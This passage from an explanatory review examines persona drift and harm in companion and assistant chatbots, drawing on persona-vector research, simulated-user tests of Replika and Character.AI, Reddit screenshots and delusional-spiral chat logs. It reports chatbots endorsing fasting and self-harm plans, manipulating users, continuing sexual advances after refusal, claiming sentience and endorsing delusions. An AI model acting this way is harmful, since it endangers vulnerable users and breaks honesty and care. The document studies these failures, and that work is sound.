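The replayed case studies bear more directly on the persona test because they provide the comparison the test requires. Lu's team fed the same user messages to the capped models, and the harmful replies disappeared when the persona held. Qwen still offered emotional support but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. The match is imperfect because the user's lines were fixed in advance, whereas a real person who received a gentler answer would have written something different next. A simulated user also cannot come to harm, so the replay shows a change in the chatbot's replies but not what would have happened to the person.

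### Persona vectors

A model's position on the Assistant Axis shows how far it has moved, but not whether it has become an angel or a demon. Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors (2025) measures particular traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as "sycophantic". An automated procedure collects responses that show the trait and responses that do not, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

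Developers can also track a model's position along a persona vector during training, which can show them that fine-tuning has shifted the model's character before any user notices. This would help with a case like the flattery in GPT-4o. An engineer would look for the fault in the update if the sycophancy reading was already high in fresh conversations, and in the conversation if the reading started low and rose from turn to turn.

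The vectors work less well as a repair. In a proposed method called preventative steering, developers add the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that training puts less pressure on the model to develop the trait itself. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports on models whose fine-tuning data raised the rate at which they expressed unwanted traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the traits. It also changed how the models handled harmful requests, mostly for the better, though not when the trait was sycophancy in a Llama model. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

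Some traits are also hard to extract with the standard method. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered the vector for one such trait from a related, fine-tuned version of the model. It also rejects the common picture of traits as sliders that a developer can set one by one, partly because some traits interfere with each other when combined. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that a persona vector summarises a model's internal representation and does not fully explain the behaviour. A persona vector reading would therefore be useful evidence in an incident file but couldn't establish the cause.

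### Later tests of the findings

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction on Qwen in 31 languages. Their English axis, extracted with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, matched the published one almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Other languages matched less well, from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and the match was generally worse for languages with less text on the web.

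The English limit used in capping did not transfer to any of the 30 other languages, because the model's default in each lay below it. A monitor calibrated in English would therefore flag a Swahili speaker's assistant as drifting before the conversation began, and capping would alter its normal answers. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no human speaker checked, although two separate Swahili runs agreed with each other far better than either did with English.

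*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the finding that coding keeps a model in character. The researchers collected 57 long working sessions, most of them in software engineering, that programmers had donated. They copied one session at 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. After filler text of the same length, a model would typically answer that it had no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 of how well they kept the Assistant's manner, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

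The two results are compatible. The conversations in *The Assistant Axis* had at most 15 turns and stayed on task, while the donated sessions ran to as many as 2,484 user messages and the test questions went off task. Ding and colleagues also found that the shift was often present at the first point they measured and did not grow steadily, which makes it closer to a sudden change of manner than to persona drift. The change is mild, too. A chatbot with a favourite programming language would go under "persona lost, no harm" in a table of persona and outcome. The scoring is open to dispute, since a check with other judges gave a Cohen's kappa of only 0.42.

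A model given a persona can also drift back towards its default character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that when three commercial models were prompted to be sarcastic or cold, the sarcastic versions became less hostile over many turns, the cold ones became warmer and more humanlike, and both converged on the model's usual manner. Earlier work cited in *The Assistant Axis* attributes such fading to models paying less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. A companion character built on a general-purpose model could therefore lose its persona by reverting to the Assistant, while an unprompted Assistant loses its persona by becoming something like a companion. A tracker with a single field for "drift" would not distinguish the two.

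### Consumer models and simulated users

Lu's team could not look inside the models that most people use, and none of the three they studied was a frontier model or used the step-by-step reasoning that many current products have. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026, judging them only by their replies. Claude Sonnet 4 played four adult users, among them a student worried about a midterm and a recently widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary request and then, over up to 12 turns, treated the chatbot more and more as a person, grew attached to it or came to depend on it. In one condition the user did all three, and in a control condition none. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment), so Claude Sonnet 4 both played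 the users and judged the replies.

The table gives the first judge's scores. The middle column averages all conditions. The last column shows how much the score for encouraging attachment changed with each turn when the user did all three things at once.

| Model | Mean score | Change per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.04 |
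| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Grok Fast | 0.99 | +0.23 |

The Gemini and Grok models moved steadily towards the user's view of the relationship, the pattern expected from persona drift. GPT-5 scored higher under this pressure than in the control condition but did not get worse from turn to turn, so its result looks more like a fixed way of responding to such users than drift. Models from the same company resembled each other more than they resembled models of similar size from other companies. Singh and colleagues infer that post-training determines how high models score, and that companies could lower these scores.

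The ranking of the models is the most reliable result because the two judges agreed on it almost perfectly, but they disagreed about much else. On the first judge's scores, six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more under combined pressure than in the control condition. On the second judge's scores, only four did. In 7 of 24 more specific comparisons, one judge found an increase and the other a decrease. The first judge is also an older model related to the two that ranked best, although the second judge, from a competitor, ranked them best too. No human raters have checked either judge's scores yet.

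Most of this work relies on simulated users, which is a weakness. In CoMPASS, the model that plays the user is told to keep escalating even when the chatbot pushes back, which a lonely person might or might not do. Simulated users can also drift from their own character. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a measurement like the Assistant Axis for the user's side of the conversation, and the models playing users moved away from that role as the conversation went on. Some of a chatbot's apparent drift in a long simulation could therefore start with the simulated user. To reduce this risk, Lu's team used three different simulators and had people read the transcripts. They also called for a study with human users.

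*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) compared a role-playing chatbot with one that had the Assistant persona, using human participants. They predicted the role-playing chatbot's behaviour less accurately, both before and after talking to it. In a separate analysis, its behaviour also changed more in response to simulated user messages than the Assistant's did. A companion that stays in its role may therefore not be predictable to the person using it. Tests of companion products address this question directly.

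### The default and the intended character

*The Assistant Axis* treats the character a model shows under neutral prompts as the one its developer intended. This is a fair approximation for a well-tested general assistant. But if the axis had been computed for GPT-4o after the faulty update, a flattering reply would have scored as perfectly in character. The developer's intention may also be vaguer than a single point in activation space suggests. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that post-training never defined the assistant coherently, and that models fill the gaps with patterns from their training text.

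A companion chatbot written as a devoted lover would probably be far from the Assistant end of the axis from its first message, and would stay there while doing exactly what its author wanted. If a tracker treated a low position on the axis as proof of persona breakdown, it would label nearly every romantic companion as broken.

An investigator could avoid both errors by building the reference point from the intended character instead. They would run the chatbot in many fresh conversations with its system prompt and character card in place, and discard replies that a reader judged to be off the card. They would then average the activations of the rest, much as Lu's team did for their 275 roles. The distance between that average and the activations of the replies in the incident would measure how far the chatbot had departed from its intended character. The method needs the card, the prompt,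 the exact version of the model and access to its activations. For closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, only the company can supply all four.

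## Tests of companion chatbots that stay in character

Researchers outside Luka and Character.AI can still test the companions by opening accounts and judging the replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) paired simulated users who had serious mental health problems with a romantic partner on Replika and counted the harmful answers. The simulated users wanted a devoted partner and did not try to push Replika out of that role, so the study comes close to a direct test for persona-design harm.

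### Nine simulated users on Replika

Juneja and Lomidze created nine simulated users. Eight were a man and a woman each with depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder. The ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Three language models drafted descriptions of each user's background, traits, goals and way of speaking. A clinical psychologist reviewed the drafts and consistently preferred ChatGPT's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then played the users. The researchers chose it from seven models partly because it rarely interrupted the role-play with safety messages.

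To validate the users, the researchers had each fill in a standard questionnaire for its condition. All eight users with a clinical condition scored above the threshold. The two with PTSD scored 77 and 72 out of 80, against a threshold of 33. A separate evaluator, also run on Gemini, checked every message before it went to Replika and sent it back for a rewrite if it did not fit the user or the scenario. About a quarter of the drafts needed rewriting. Two researchers also rated 100 of the messages. The evaluator had accepted 70 of the 74 that both found acceptable, but also 10 of the other 26.

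The researchers opened paid Replika accounts in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each user first had 40 exchanges about family, work and hobbies, because a companion may treat a new account differently from an established one. The user then went through nine scenarios of about 15 turns each, four written for its condition and five shared by all users. In total, the test covered 25 different scenarios and 1,674 exchanges.

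GPT-5 sorted Replika's replies into four types: supportive or mirroring, neutral, redirecting, and rejecting or setting a boundary. It also labelled each reply harmful or harmless given the message it answered, since reassurance can help a user worried about work but harm one planning to starve themselves.

Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of the replies were harmful. Their breakdown by type of user adds up to about 14.2%, so the total is approximate. It also includes the opening small talk, and within the scenarios alone the rate was about 18%. The rates varied widely:

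| Scenario | Simulated users | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Planning extreme exercise after eating | Eating disorder | 62.5% |
| Feeling judged for not eating | Eating disorder | 62.5% |
| Vowing to skip meals | Eating disorder | 56.2% |
| Drinking every night to manage flashbacks | PTSD | 56.2% |
| Bringing a knife into sexual role-play | All | 48.6% |
| Withdrawing from other people | Depression | 46.9% |
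| Imagining violent revenge | Incel | 31.2% |
| Thinking others would be better off without them | Depression | 0% |
| All four anxiety scenarios | Anxiety | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 16 replies per user in each scenario, so 62.5% would be 20 of 32 replies and 31.2% would be 5 of 16. With so few replies, the order of the scenarios in the table is less certain than the difference between the highest and lowest rates. The users with anxiety received some harmful replies, but only in the shared scenarios.

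### Harm from supportive replies

By the paper's breakdown, all but two of the roughly 237 harmful replies were supportive or mirroring. Replies of this type made up 91% of everything Replika wrote, so they would account for most of the harmful replies even if every type were equally likely to be harmful. But about 15% of them were harmful, compared with about 1% of the rest. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because a reply that refuses a dangerous request will rarely count as harmful.

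When a user announced a risky plan, 65.8% of the replies were harmful, compared with 13.6% when the user expressed a harmful belief. When a user with an eating disorder vowed to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support the plan "no matter what". Replika also told a depressed user who was withdrawing from people that they needed nobody else.

A devoted partner who backs whatever the user wants would send messages like these, so on the persona test most of this harm comes from the design. The study supports that reading only indirectly, because Juneja and Lomidze measured how well the simulated users kept to their characters but not how well Replika kept to its own. Luka also markets Replika as a companion who cares, and a partner who cared about someone with an eating disorder would object to a fast. The harmful replies fit a character built to agree much better than one built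 to care. Since Replika was supportive in nearly every conversation, it is more likely that Luka built a different character from the one it wanted than that the character broke down during the conversations.

Two results suggest that a companion can protect a user without dropping its role. Replika gave no harmful replies when depressed users said that others would be better off without them, although it never answered a depressed user with a refusal or a boundary. In a sexual role-play, when the incel user ignored his girlfriend's fear, Replika stayed in character as the girlfriend and said she was scared and did not want this. The researchers' scheme counts that reply as setting a boundary. The lighthouse keeper Marek would have to break character to give a helpline number, but a character can object to a user's plan without doing so.

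The harm labels call for some caution. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' labels on 86.8% of 250 replies. If those replies resembled the full set, marking every reply harmless would have matched them about 85% of the time, so the 86.8% is by itself weak evidence that GPT-5 can identify harmful replies. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models as judges of companion conversations. Even the stronger models had trouble recognising manipulation, and they flagged some harmless conversations. A model judge may therefore miss the guilt and possessiveness that a harmful persona is likely to produce, while overcounting harm elsewhere.

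### Character.AI and other platforms

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with the same users and scenarios, collecting 1,586 exchanges. They avoided characters with openly toxic descriptions, such as "Alice the Bully", and chose two popular neutral ones, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". The harm rate was 35.7%, more than twice Replika's. Supportive or mirroring replies were again the main problem, and 60.3% of them were harmful when the user had announced a risky plan. Two characters cannot represent a catalogue of millions, but the result shows that even characters not written to be cruel can do harm.

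An independent test compared companion apps with general assistants on users in crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted "red flags", meaning signs of a harmful response, in each trial conversation. It classed a trial as high-intensity if it had five or more. The rates of high-intensity trials were:

| Chatbot | Type | High-intensity trials |
|---|---|---|
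| Character.AI, therapist character | Companion platform | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | Companion platform | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend character | Companion platform | 85.0% |
| Replika | Companion platform | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came between the two other assistants, at 28% to 43%. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of trials but still gave harmful answers. Even Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one red flag in 46.7% of trials.

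These figures make it harder to conclude from a high harm rate alone that a persona is harmful. Grok is not a companion app, yet it did about as badly as the companions. On Character.AI, the bully was barely worse than the friend. If the character cards had caused most of the harm, the rates for those two should have differed more. Their similarity suggests a cause the characters share, such as the underlying model or the platform's rules.

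The three characters would also get different mechanism labels. A bully who stays in character is supposed to be cruel, so the harm comes from the card. A therapist character that fails to recognise a crisis and direct the user to help has departed from its role, assuming its card describes a competent therapist. A coder who applied the persona test could reasonably put the bully's harm under design and the therapist's under breakdown, even though the rates of 86.7% and 92.5% look like one problem.

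The timing of harm also does not show whether a chatbot lost its character or is harmful by design. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models built to play characters, in dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns. For eight of the ten, the rate of unsafe dialogues rose with every increase in length. Of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, 16.42% did so at the first reply and 43.56% after the third turn. This resembles persona drift, but the same pattern can appear when the character does not change and the user's requests become more dangerous, because an agreeable partner does no harm until the user proposes something harmful. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to score both safety and fidelity to the character at each turn.

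### Whether better role-play costs safety

Most of the experiments that measure both fidelity and safety use characters from fiction. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, scored nine models on role-play, including knowledge of the character and speaking style, and on safety. They report a trade-off in all nine. For each model, they converted its average safety score S and its average role-play score U into shares:

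P_S = e^S / (e^S + e^U)  and  P_U = e^U / (e^S + e^U)

The two shares always add up to 1, so a model with a larger share for safety must have a smaller one for role-play, even if it is better than its rivals at both. The comparison of the nine models therefore can't show that improving safety makes role-play worse, or the reverse.

Tang and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, on role-play dialogue and raised the proportion of villains' lines in steps from 0 to 50%. As the proportion rose, the model imitated its characters better and did worse on tests of bias and offensiveness. The researchers had picked the characters for their potential to produce harmful content, so a kinder set might not have the same effect.

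The researchers then tried to reduce the loss of safety with a method in which the model estimates how much weight to give safety and role-play before it writes each reply. Safety gets more weight when the user's question touches on what makes the character dangerous. An optional step adds more training examples of these high-risk exchanges. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Higher scores are better.

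| Model and training | Role-play | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 8B, with DPO added | 0.614 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3 8B, new method with high-risk examples | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, new method | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, new method with high-risk examples | 0.644 | 0.722 |

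DPO improved Llama's role-play but reduced its safety, while the new method improved both. With Mistral, the high-risk examples improved safety further but lowered role-play below its starting point. Better fidelity therefore often reduces safety, but how much depends on the training. The safety scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they measure whether a model can pick out an unsafe answer, which is easier than giving a safe one to a distressed user.

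Training a model to play a character can apparently weaken its safeguards, whatever the character is like. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) compared a version of Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning for role-play. Averaged over ten roles, its role-play score rose from 21.50 to 27.62 and its safety score fell from 95.06 to 83.32. Models trained to play Stephen Hawking also did not reliably refuse harmful requests, although nothing in his character calls for answering them.

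Safety training may also make a model worse at playing harmful characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, gave 18 models and model variants 800 characters to play, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted points for speech or actions that did not fit the character's description. The average fidelity score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed characters and egoists, so selfishness alone was enough to make a character harder to play. Models often replaced a villain's scheming with open aggression, as in one scene where two cunning rulers ended up shouting at each other.

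Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, and Claude models, which they regard as strongly safety-trained, ranked in the lower half for villains. But they did not measure safety, and Qwen3-Max ranked last. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in their source collection, so models may have had fewer examples to learn from. If their explanation is right, a "possessive boyfriend" running on a safety-trained model would be less manipulative without anyone rewriting the card. That would be a persona breakdown that benefits users.

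### Fifteen patterns of harmful reply

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is based on 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The cases involved general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companions on Character.AI and similar apps. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what had followed, then wrote a total of 2,160 variations with users of different ages, genders and incomes. In each scenario, the user's messages became more serious in stages taken from clinical models of the condition.

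Four models answered these messages: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Euryale, a community-made model that people use for companionship and role-play. GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made the situation better, worse or neither, and classed 51,693 replies, about 37%, as making it worse. The researchers converted each of these replies, together with the message it answered, into a numerical summary of its meaning. They then used k-means clustering, which groups points that lie close together. This gave four categories and fifteen narrower patterns:

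| Category | Share of harmful replies | Patterns | Example of a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression escalation | 22.5% | 2 | Encouraging revenge |
| Emotional minimisation | 35.1% | 2 | Playing down distress |
| Maladaptive support | 29.8% | 9 | Romanticising attachment to an AI |
| Eating disorder enablement | 12.6% | 2 | Praising a skipped meal |

GPT-5-mini also named the fifteen patterns and gave three of them the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress". The patterns are therefore better understood as groups of similar exchanges than as distinct kinds of failure.

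None of the patterns depends on whether a chatbot kept or lost its persona, and the study could not have detected such a link. The researchers ran the models without system prompts, so the scenarios they made from the original cases left out the companions' characters. GPT-5-mini also judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so it could not detect a change of character.

Some patterns would still get a different mechanism label depending on which kind of chatbot wrote the reply. In the pattern for romanticised attachment, Gemma comforted a user who was grieving for a discontinued chatbot and offered itself as a lasting presence, which is a departure for a general assistant but normal for a companion. Another pattern consists almost entirely of Llama's replies that it could not help. In a crisis, a companion that replied this way would be breaking character, while an assistant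 would only be unhelpful. A tracker could therefore use the fifteen patterns as harm labels but not as mechanism labels.

GPT-5's replies improved the situation 76% of the time at the first stage and 93% at the fourth, as the crisis became more explicit. Euryale's replies did so about 26% of the time at each of the first four stages, which suggests that the low rate came from its training rather than from drift. But the study did not test the model Euryale was made from, so it can't show whether the role-play training was responsible.

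The study also compared simulated users by age. The odds that a reply improved the situation were 7% higher for teenagers than for adults and 23.5% lower for elderly users. These odds come from models without a companion persona, so they are a poor guide to what a teenager would encounter on a companion app. Character.AI no longer lets under-18s chat, and tests with adult accounts would not reproduce the conditions under which the 14-year-old in Florida used it.

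### Comparing one model with and without a persona

Replika and Claude Sonnet 5 differ in their underlying models, their safety rules and their personas, so any of the three could explain the gap between their harm rates. A researcher could isolate the persona by running one model twice with the same simulated users, once as a companion and once as its default Assistant. With q as the rate of harmful replies for the intact companion and r as the rate for the Assistant, the formula for a departure's share of the risk also gives the companion persona's share:

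(q − r) / q

Suppose, hypothetically, that 18% of the companion's replies were harmful, compared with 6% of the Assistant's. The persona would then account for two thirds of the companion's harmful replies. If both rates were 18%, it would account for none of them, even though the companion was in character in every one.

None of the companion tests described here makes this comparison, though *Beware of Your Po!* comes closest. If its safety scores are percentages of safe answers, role-play training raised the unsafe share from about 5% to about 17%, which would account for roughly 70% of the unsafe answers afterwards. But the study trained the model instead of just giving it a persona, and its characters were not companions. Its tests also used harmful requests rather than conversations with a lonely or distressed person.

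The missing experiment would compare the same model with and without the companion persona. Anyone with an openly available model could run it by changing only the system prompt, but only Luka could run it on Replika. A third version, equally affectionate but written to object to fasting and encourage other friendships, would show how much harm a better design could prevent. Juneja and Lomidze recommend a similar change, in which a companion moves from support to gentle challenge when a user shows signs of risk. Their simulated users could test it if the researchers also scored whether the companion remained recognisably the same character.

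## What conversation logs from deployed chatbots show

Tests with simulated users don't show how a chatbot's replies affect real people, so some researchers have studied real conversations instead. They have used screenshots that users posted online and complete chat histories that users handed over. Neither source usually includes the chatbot's system prompt or settings, so anyone applying the persona test has to infer the intended character.

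### Replika screenshots from Reddit

Zhang and colleagues downloaded the public data of r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for Replika users, for the six years to 14 March 2023. Members often post screenshots of their chats. The researchers extracted the text from 40,243 images, attributed text on the left to Replika and text on the right to the user, and discarded 4,853 images that had no usable text. They paired each of the remaining 35,390 excerpts, which came from 10,149 users, with the post in which the user had shared it.

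The team based its first codebook on existing taxonomies of AI harm, with categories such as emotional harm, loss of agency and financial loss. When two researchers tried it on 400 random excerpts, it proved to focus on adverse outcomes and miss problems specific to a relationship with a chatbot, such as manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. Screenshots also rarely show outcomes, because they end before the user has lost money or friends. The team rewrote the codebook around what the chatbot did, borrowing categories such as disregard and dominance from research on human relationships. The new version had 12 categories of behaviour, and further coding added a thirteenth.

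The two coders reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.67 in every category on a fresh sample of 400 excerpts. They then split another 1,200, bringing the hand-coded total to 2,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the remaining 33,390. Its kappa with the human coders was 0.66 on the 2,000 excerpts and 0.75 on a later check of excerpts it had labelled harmful.

In total, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) were classified as containing harmful behaviour. This figure is probably too high, because human coders found harm in only 454 (22.7%) of their 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts. If the total includes those 454, GPT-4o found harm in about 29.7% of the rest, some 2,300 more excerpts than it would have at the human coders' rate. The definition of harm was also broad. It covered excerpts in which users reported harm or reacted with sadness, anger or fear, and those in which nobody complained but the behaviour could have led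 to harm.

### Who began the harmful behaviour

Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in each harm by whether the chatbot or the user began the harmful behaviour, and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged or allowed it. This gives four roles, shown here with examples from Replika.

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
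| **Chatbot begins it** | Perpetrator: insults a user without provocation | Instigator: brings up smoking and calls it cool |
| **User begins it** | Facilitator: offers to help a user who wants to drink heavily | Enabler: responds to a suicidal remark with enthusiasm |

The researchers suggest that the roles can help assign responsibility. The developer would be most directly responsible when the chatbot is the perpetrator, while its fault may lie in missing safeguards when the chatbot is a facilitator or enabler. The researchers do not report how often Replika took each role.

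The roles only partly match the distinction between breakdown and design. A companion that enables a dangerous plan may be doing what an agreeable character does, as in Juneja and Lomidze's tests of Replika. A companion that insults its user unprovoked has probably left a caring character. But Character.AI's "possessive boyfriend" would also count as a perpetrator if he started a quarrel, although his character card calls for it. The role identifies who acted first, and a coder would still need the card to know whether the act was in character.

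### The thirteen behaviours and the persona test

Zhang and colleagues did not code whether Replika kept its character. The table illustrates how the persona test would apply to their categories, assuming that Luka and the user both wanted a caring and supportive companion. The shares are percentages of the 10,314 instances in the paper's taxonomy.

| Behaviour | Share | Provisional answer | Reason |
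|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Unclear | A mistake about sport fits any character, but a claim to be human may serve the design |
| Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | Depends on the user's settings | Luka sold erotic role-play, but the advances also reached people who wanted a friend |
| Disregard | 13.2% | Breakdown | A caring friend does not dismiss a user's worries |
| Antisocial behaviour | 10.0% | Unclear | Users sometimes provoked it |
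| Physical aggression | 8.0% | Unclear | Most of it happened in role-play |
| Verbal abuse | 6.4% | Breakdown | A supportive companion does not call its user a failure |
| Control | 6.2% | Possibly design | Clinging may be part of the devotion on sale |
| Substance abuse | 4.5% | Unclear | Replika raised the subject in some cases and went along with it in others |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Unclear | The chatbot may have guessed, invented or stored what it seemed to know |
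| Manipulation | 3.5% | Possibly design | It includes pressure to buy things in the app |
| Infidelity | 3.0% | Breakdown | A devoted partner does not announce an affair |
| Biased opinion | 3.0% | Unclear | Replika volunteered some prejudice and echoed some of the user's |
| Self-harm and suicide | 2.9% | Unclear | Agreeing with a user's plan may be design, but proposing one is not |

Based on these answers, about 23% of the instances appear to involve a chatbot losing its character, and 10% appear to involve harmful design. The category alone is not enough to classify the other two thirds.

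Disregard for the user is the clearest example of a lapse in character. When a parent wrote that their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. A caring friend would have asked about the daughter, so staying in character would have prevented the harm. The model may simply have lost track of the conversation.

Control is harder to classify as either a loss of character or a harm by design. When a user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes and gave as its reason that the user wanted to spend more time with it. Seeking more of the user's time fits the devoted partner that Luka sells, so a chatbot that stayed perfectly in character would still do it. But putting the user's job at risk does not fit the caring companion in Luka's marketing.

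Erotic role-play was a premium feature for adult subscribers, but users who thought of Replika as a friend, some of them minors, also reported sexual advances, which sometimes continued after they had refused. For users who chose a friend, the advances depart from the character they set. Luka, however, had built and sold this behaviour and failed to confine it to the customers who asked for it. For a subscriber in a romantic relationship, flirting is intended, but ignoring a clear "stop" would be out of character for almost any romantic partner. One category therefore contains breakdowns of character, design faults and failed access controls, and a coder would have to separate them case by case.

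The screenshots rarely contain the information a coder would need. Each excerpt covers a few exchanges, and the user chose where it began and ended. If Replika turns cruel in the third line, the reader cannot tell whether it had been kind for a month or whether the user had asked it to play a villain. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. The excerpts also omit the relationship type, traits and subscription the user had chosen. Because Replika adapts to each user, its intended character may also have shifted. The six years cover several versions of the product.

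Zhang and colleagues attribute Replika's harms to both breakdown and design, without separating the two. They conclude that Luka designed Replika as a friendly and supportive companion and that it "diverged" into harmful behaviour, which would make all the harms breakdowns. Elsewhere they link its manipulation to commercial benefit and its tolerance of drug use to its agreeable nature, which would make those harms results of its design.

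### Chat histories of nineteen people

A complete chat history lets a reader follow the chatbot's character from the first message. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The histories came from 19 people who had suffered what the researchers call delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot build up false beliefs together. One believed he had invented faster-than-light travel. Another came to believe that OpenAI was killing sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

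Some participants answered a survey that the team ran from September 2025 to January 2026 for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few. The team excluded chat histories that were not in English, could not be read, or showed no evidence of delusion. Every history therefore contains delusion, and the study describes what such conversations contain but does not estimate how common they are.

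Most participants used a general assistant. Where the researchers knew the model, 81.0% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8% from those with GPT-5. They could not identify the model that nine participants used.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes for single messages. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score every message from 0 to 10 on how well each code fitted, given the three messages before it. The table shows some of the results. For the middle column, the share of messages with the code was calculated in each person's history, counting only messages by the speaker the code applies to, and then averaged over the 19 people.

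| Content of the message | Average share of messages | Participants with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 19 |
| Chatbot brings in mystical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 19 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 19 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 18 |
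| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 15 |

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The usual rates come from all the chat histories, including those with little or no romance, so differences between users account for part of the increase.

Romantic messages were also concentrated in the longest histories. Gemini classified 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic, which would be about 23% of all chatbot messages if chatbots wrote half of the total. The average rate per participant was only 9.1%, so the heaviest users must have had much higher rates. One participant accounted for 31% of all messages.

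To see which codes went with long conversations, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (position in the conversation)

e^β₁ is the ratio of the expected remaining conversation length after a message with the code to that after a message without it, at the same relative position. For romantic messages from the user or the chatbot, the ratio was above 2. The researchers note that romantic talk could prolong a conversation or result from a long one. The regression also doesn't control for differences between users, and people inclined to romance may write more.

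The figures on crises come from very few people. The researchers confirmed 69 messages with suicidal thoughts, and only three participants sent five or more of them. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For the 82 messages with violent thoughts, the paper gives two rates at which the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and a third in another.

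The rates for romance and sentience are more reliable than the rates for delusion, because Gemini agreed with the human raters more closely on those codes. Its kappa with the raters' majority was 0.566 across 560 messages. By code, it was 0.898 for a chatbot's romantic interest, 0.886 for claims of sentience, 0.490 for endorsing a delusion and 0.250 for a chatbot's false claims about its abilities, though each of these four figures is based on only 20 messages. Gemini also tended to flag too many messages. In a random sample of 280, the raters rejected 30 of the 49 it flagged.

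### Whose character the assistants kept

An assistant that professes love has departed from the character its developer wanted, so most of the romantic messages would count as breakdowns if judged by OpenAI's intentions. Moore and colleagues argue that general-purpose chatbots should not express romantic interest or claim sentience. They add that companies often deny optimising for the time people spend, yet every participant encountered chatbot behaviour associated with longer conversations.

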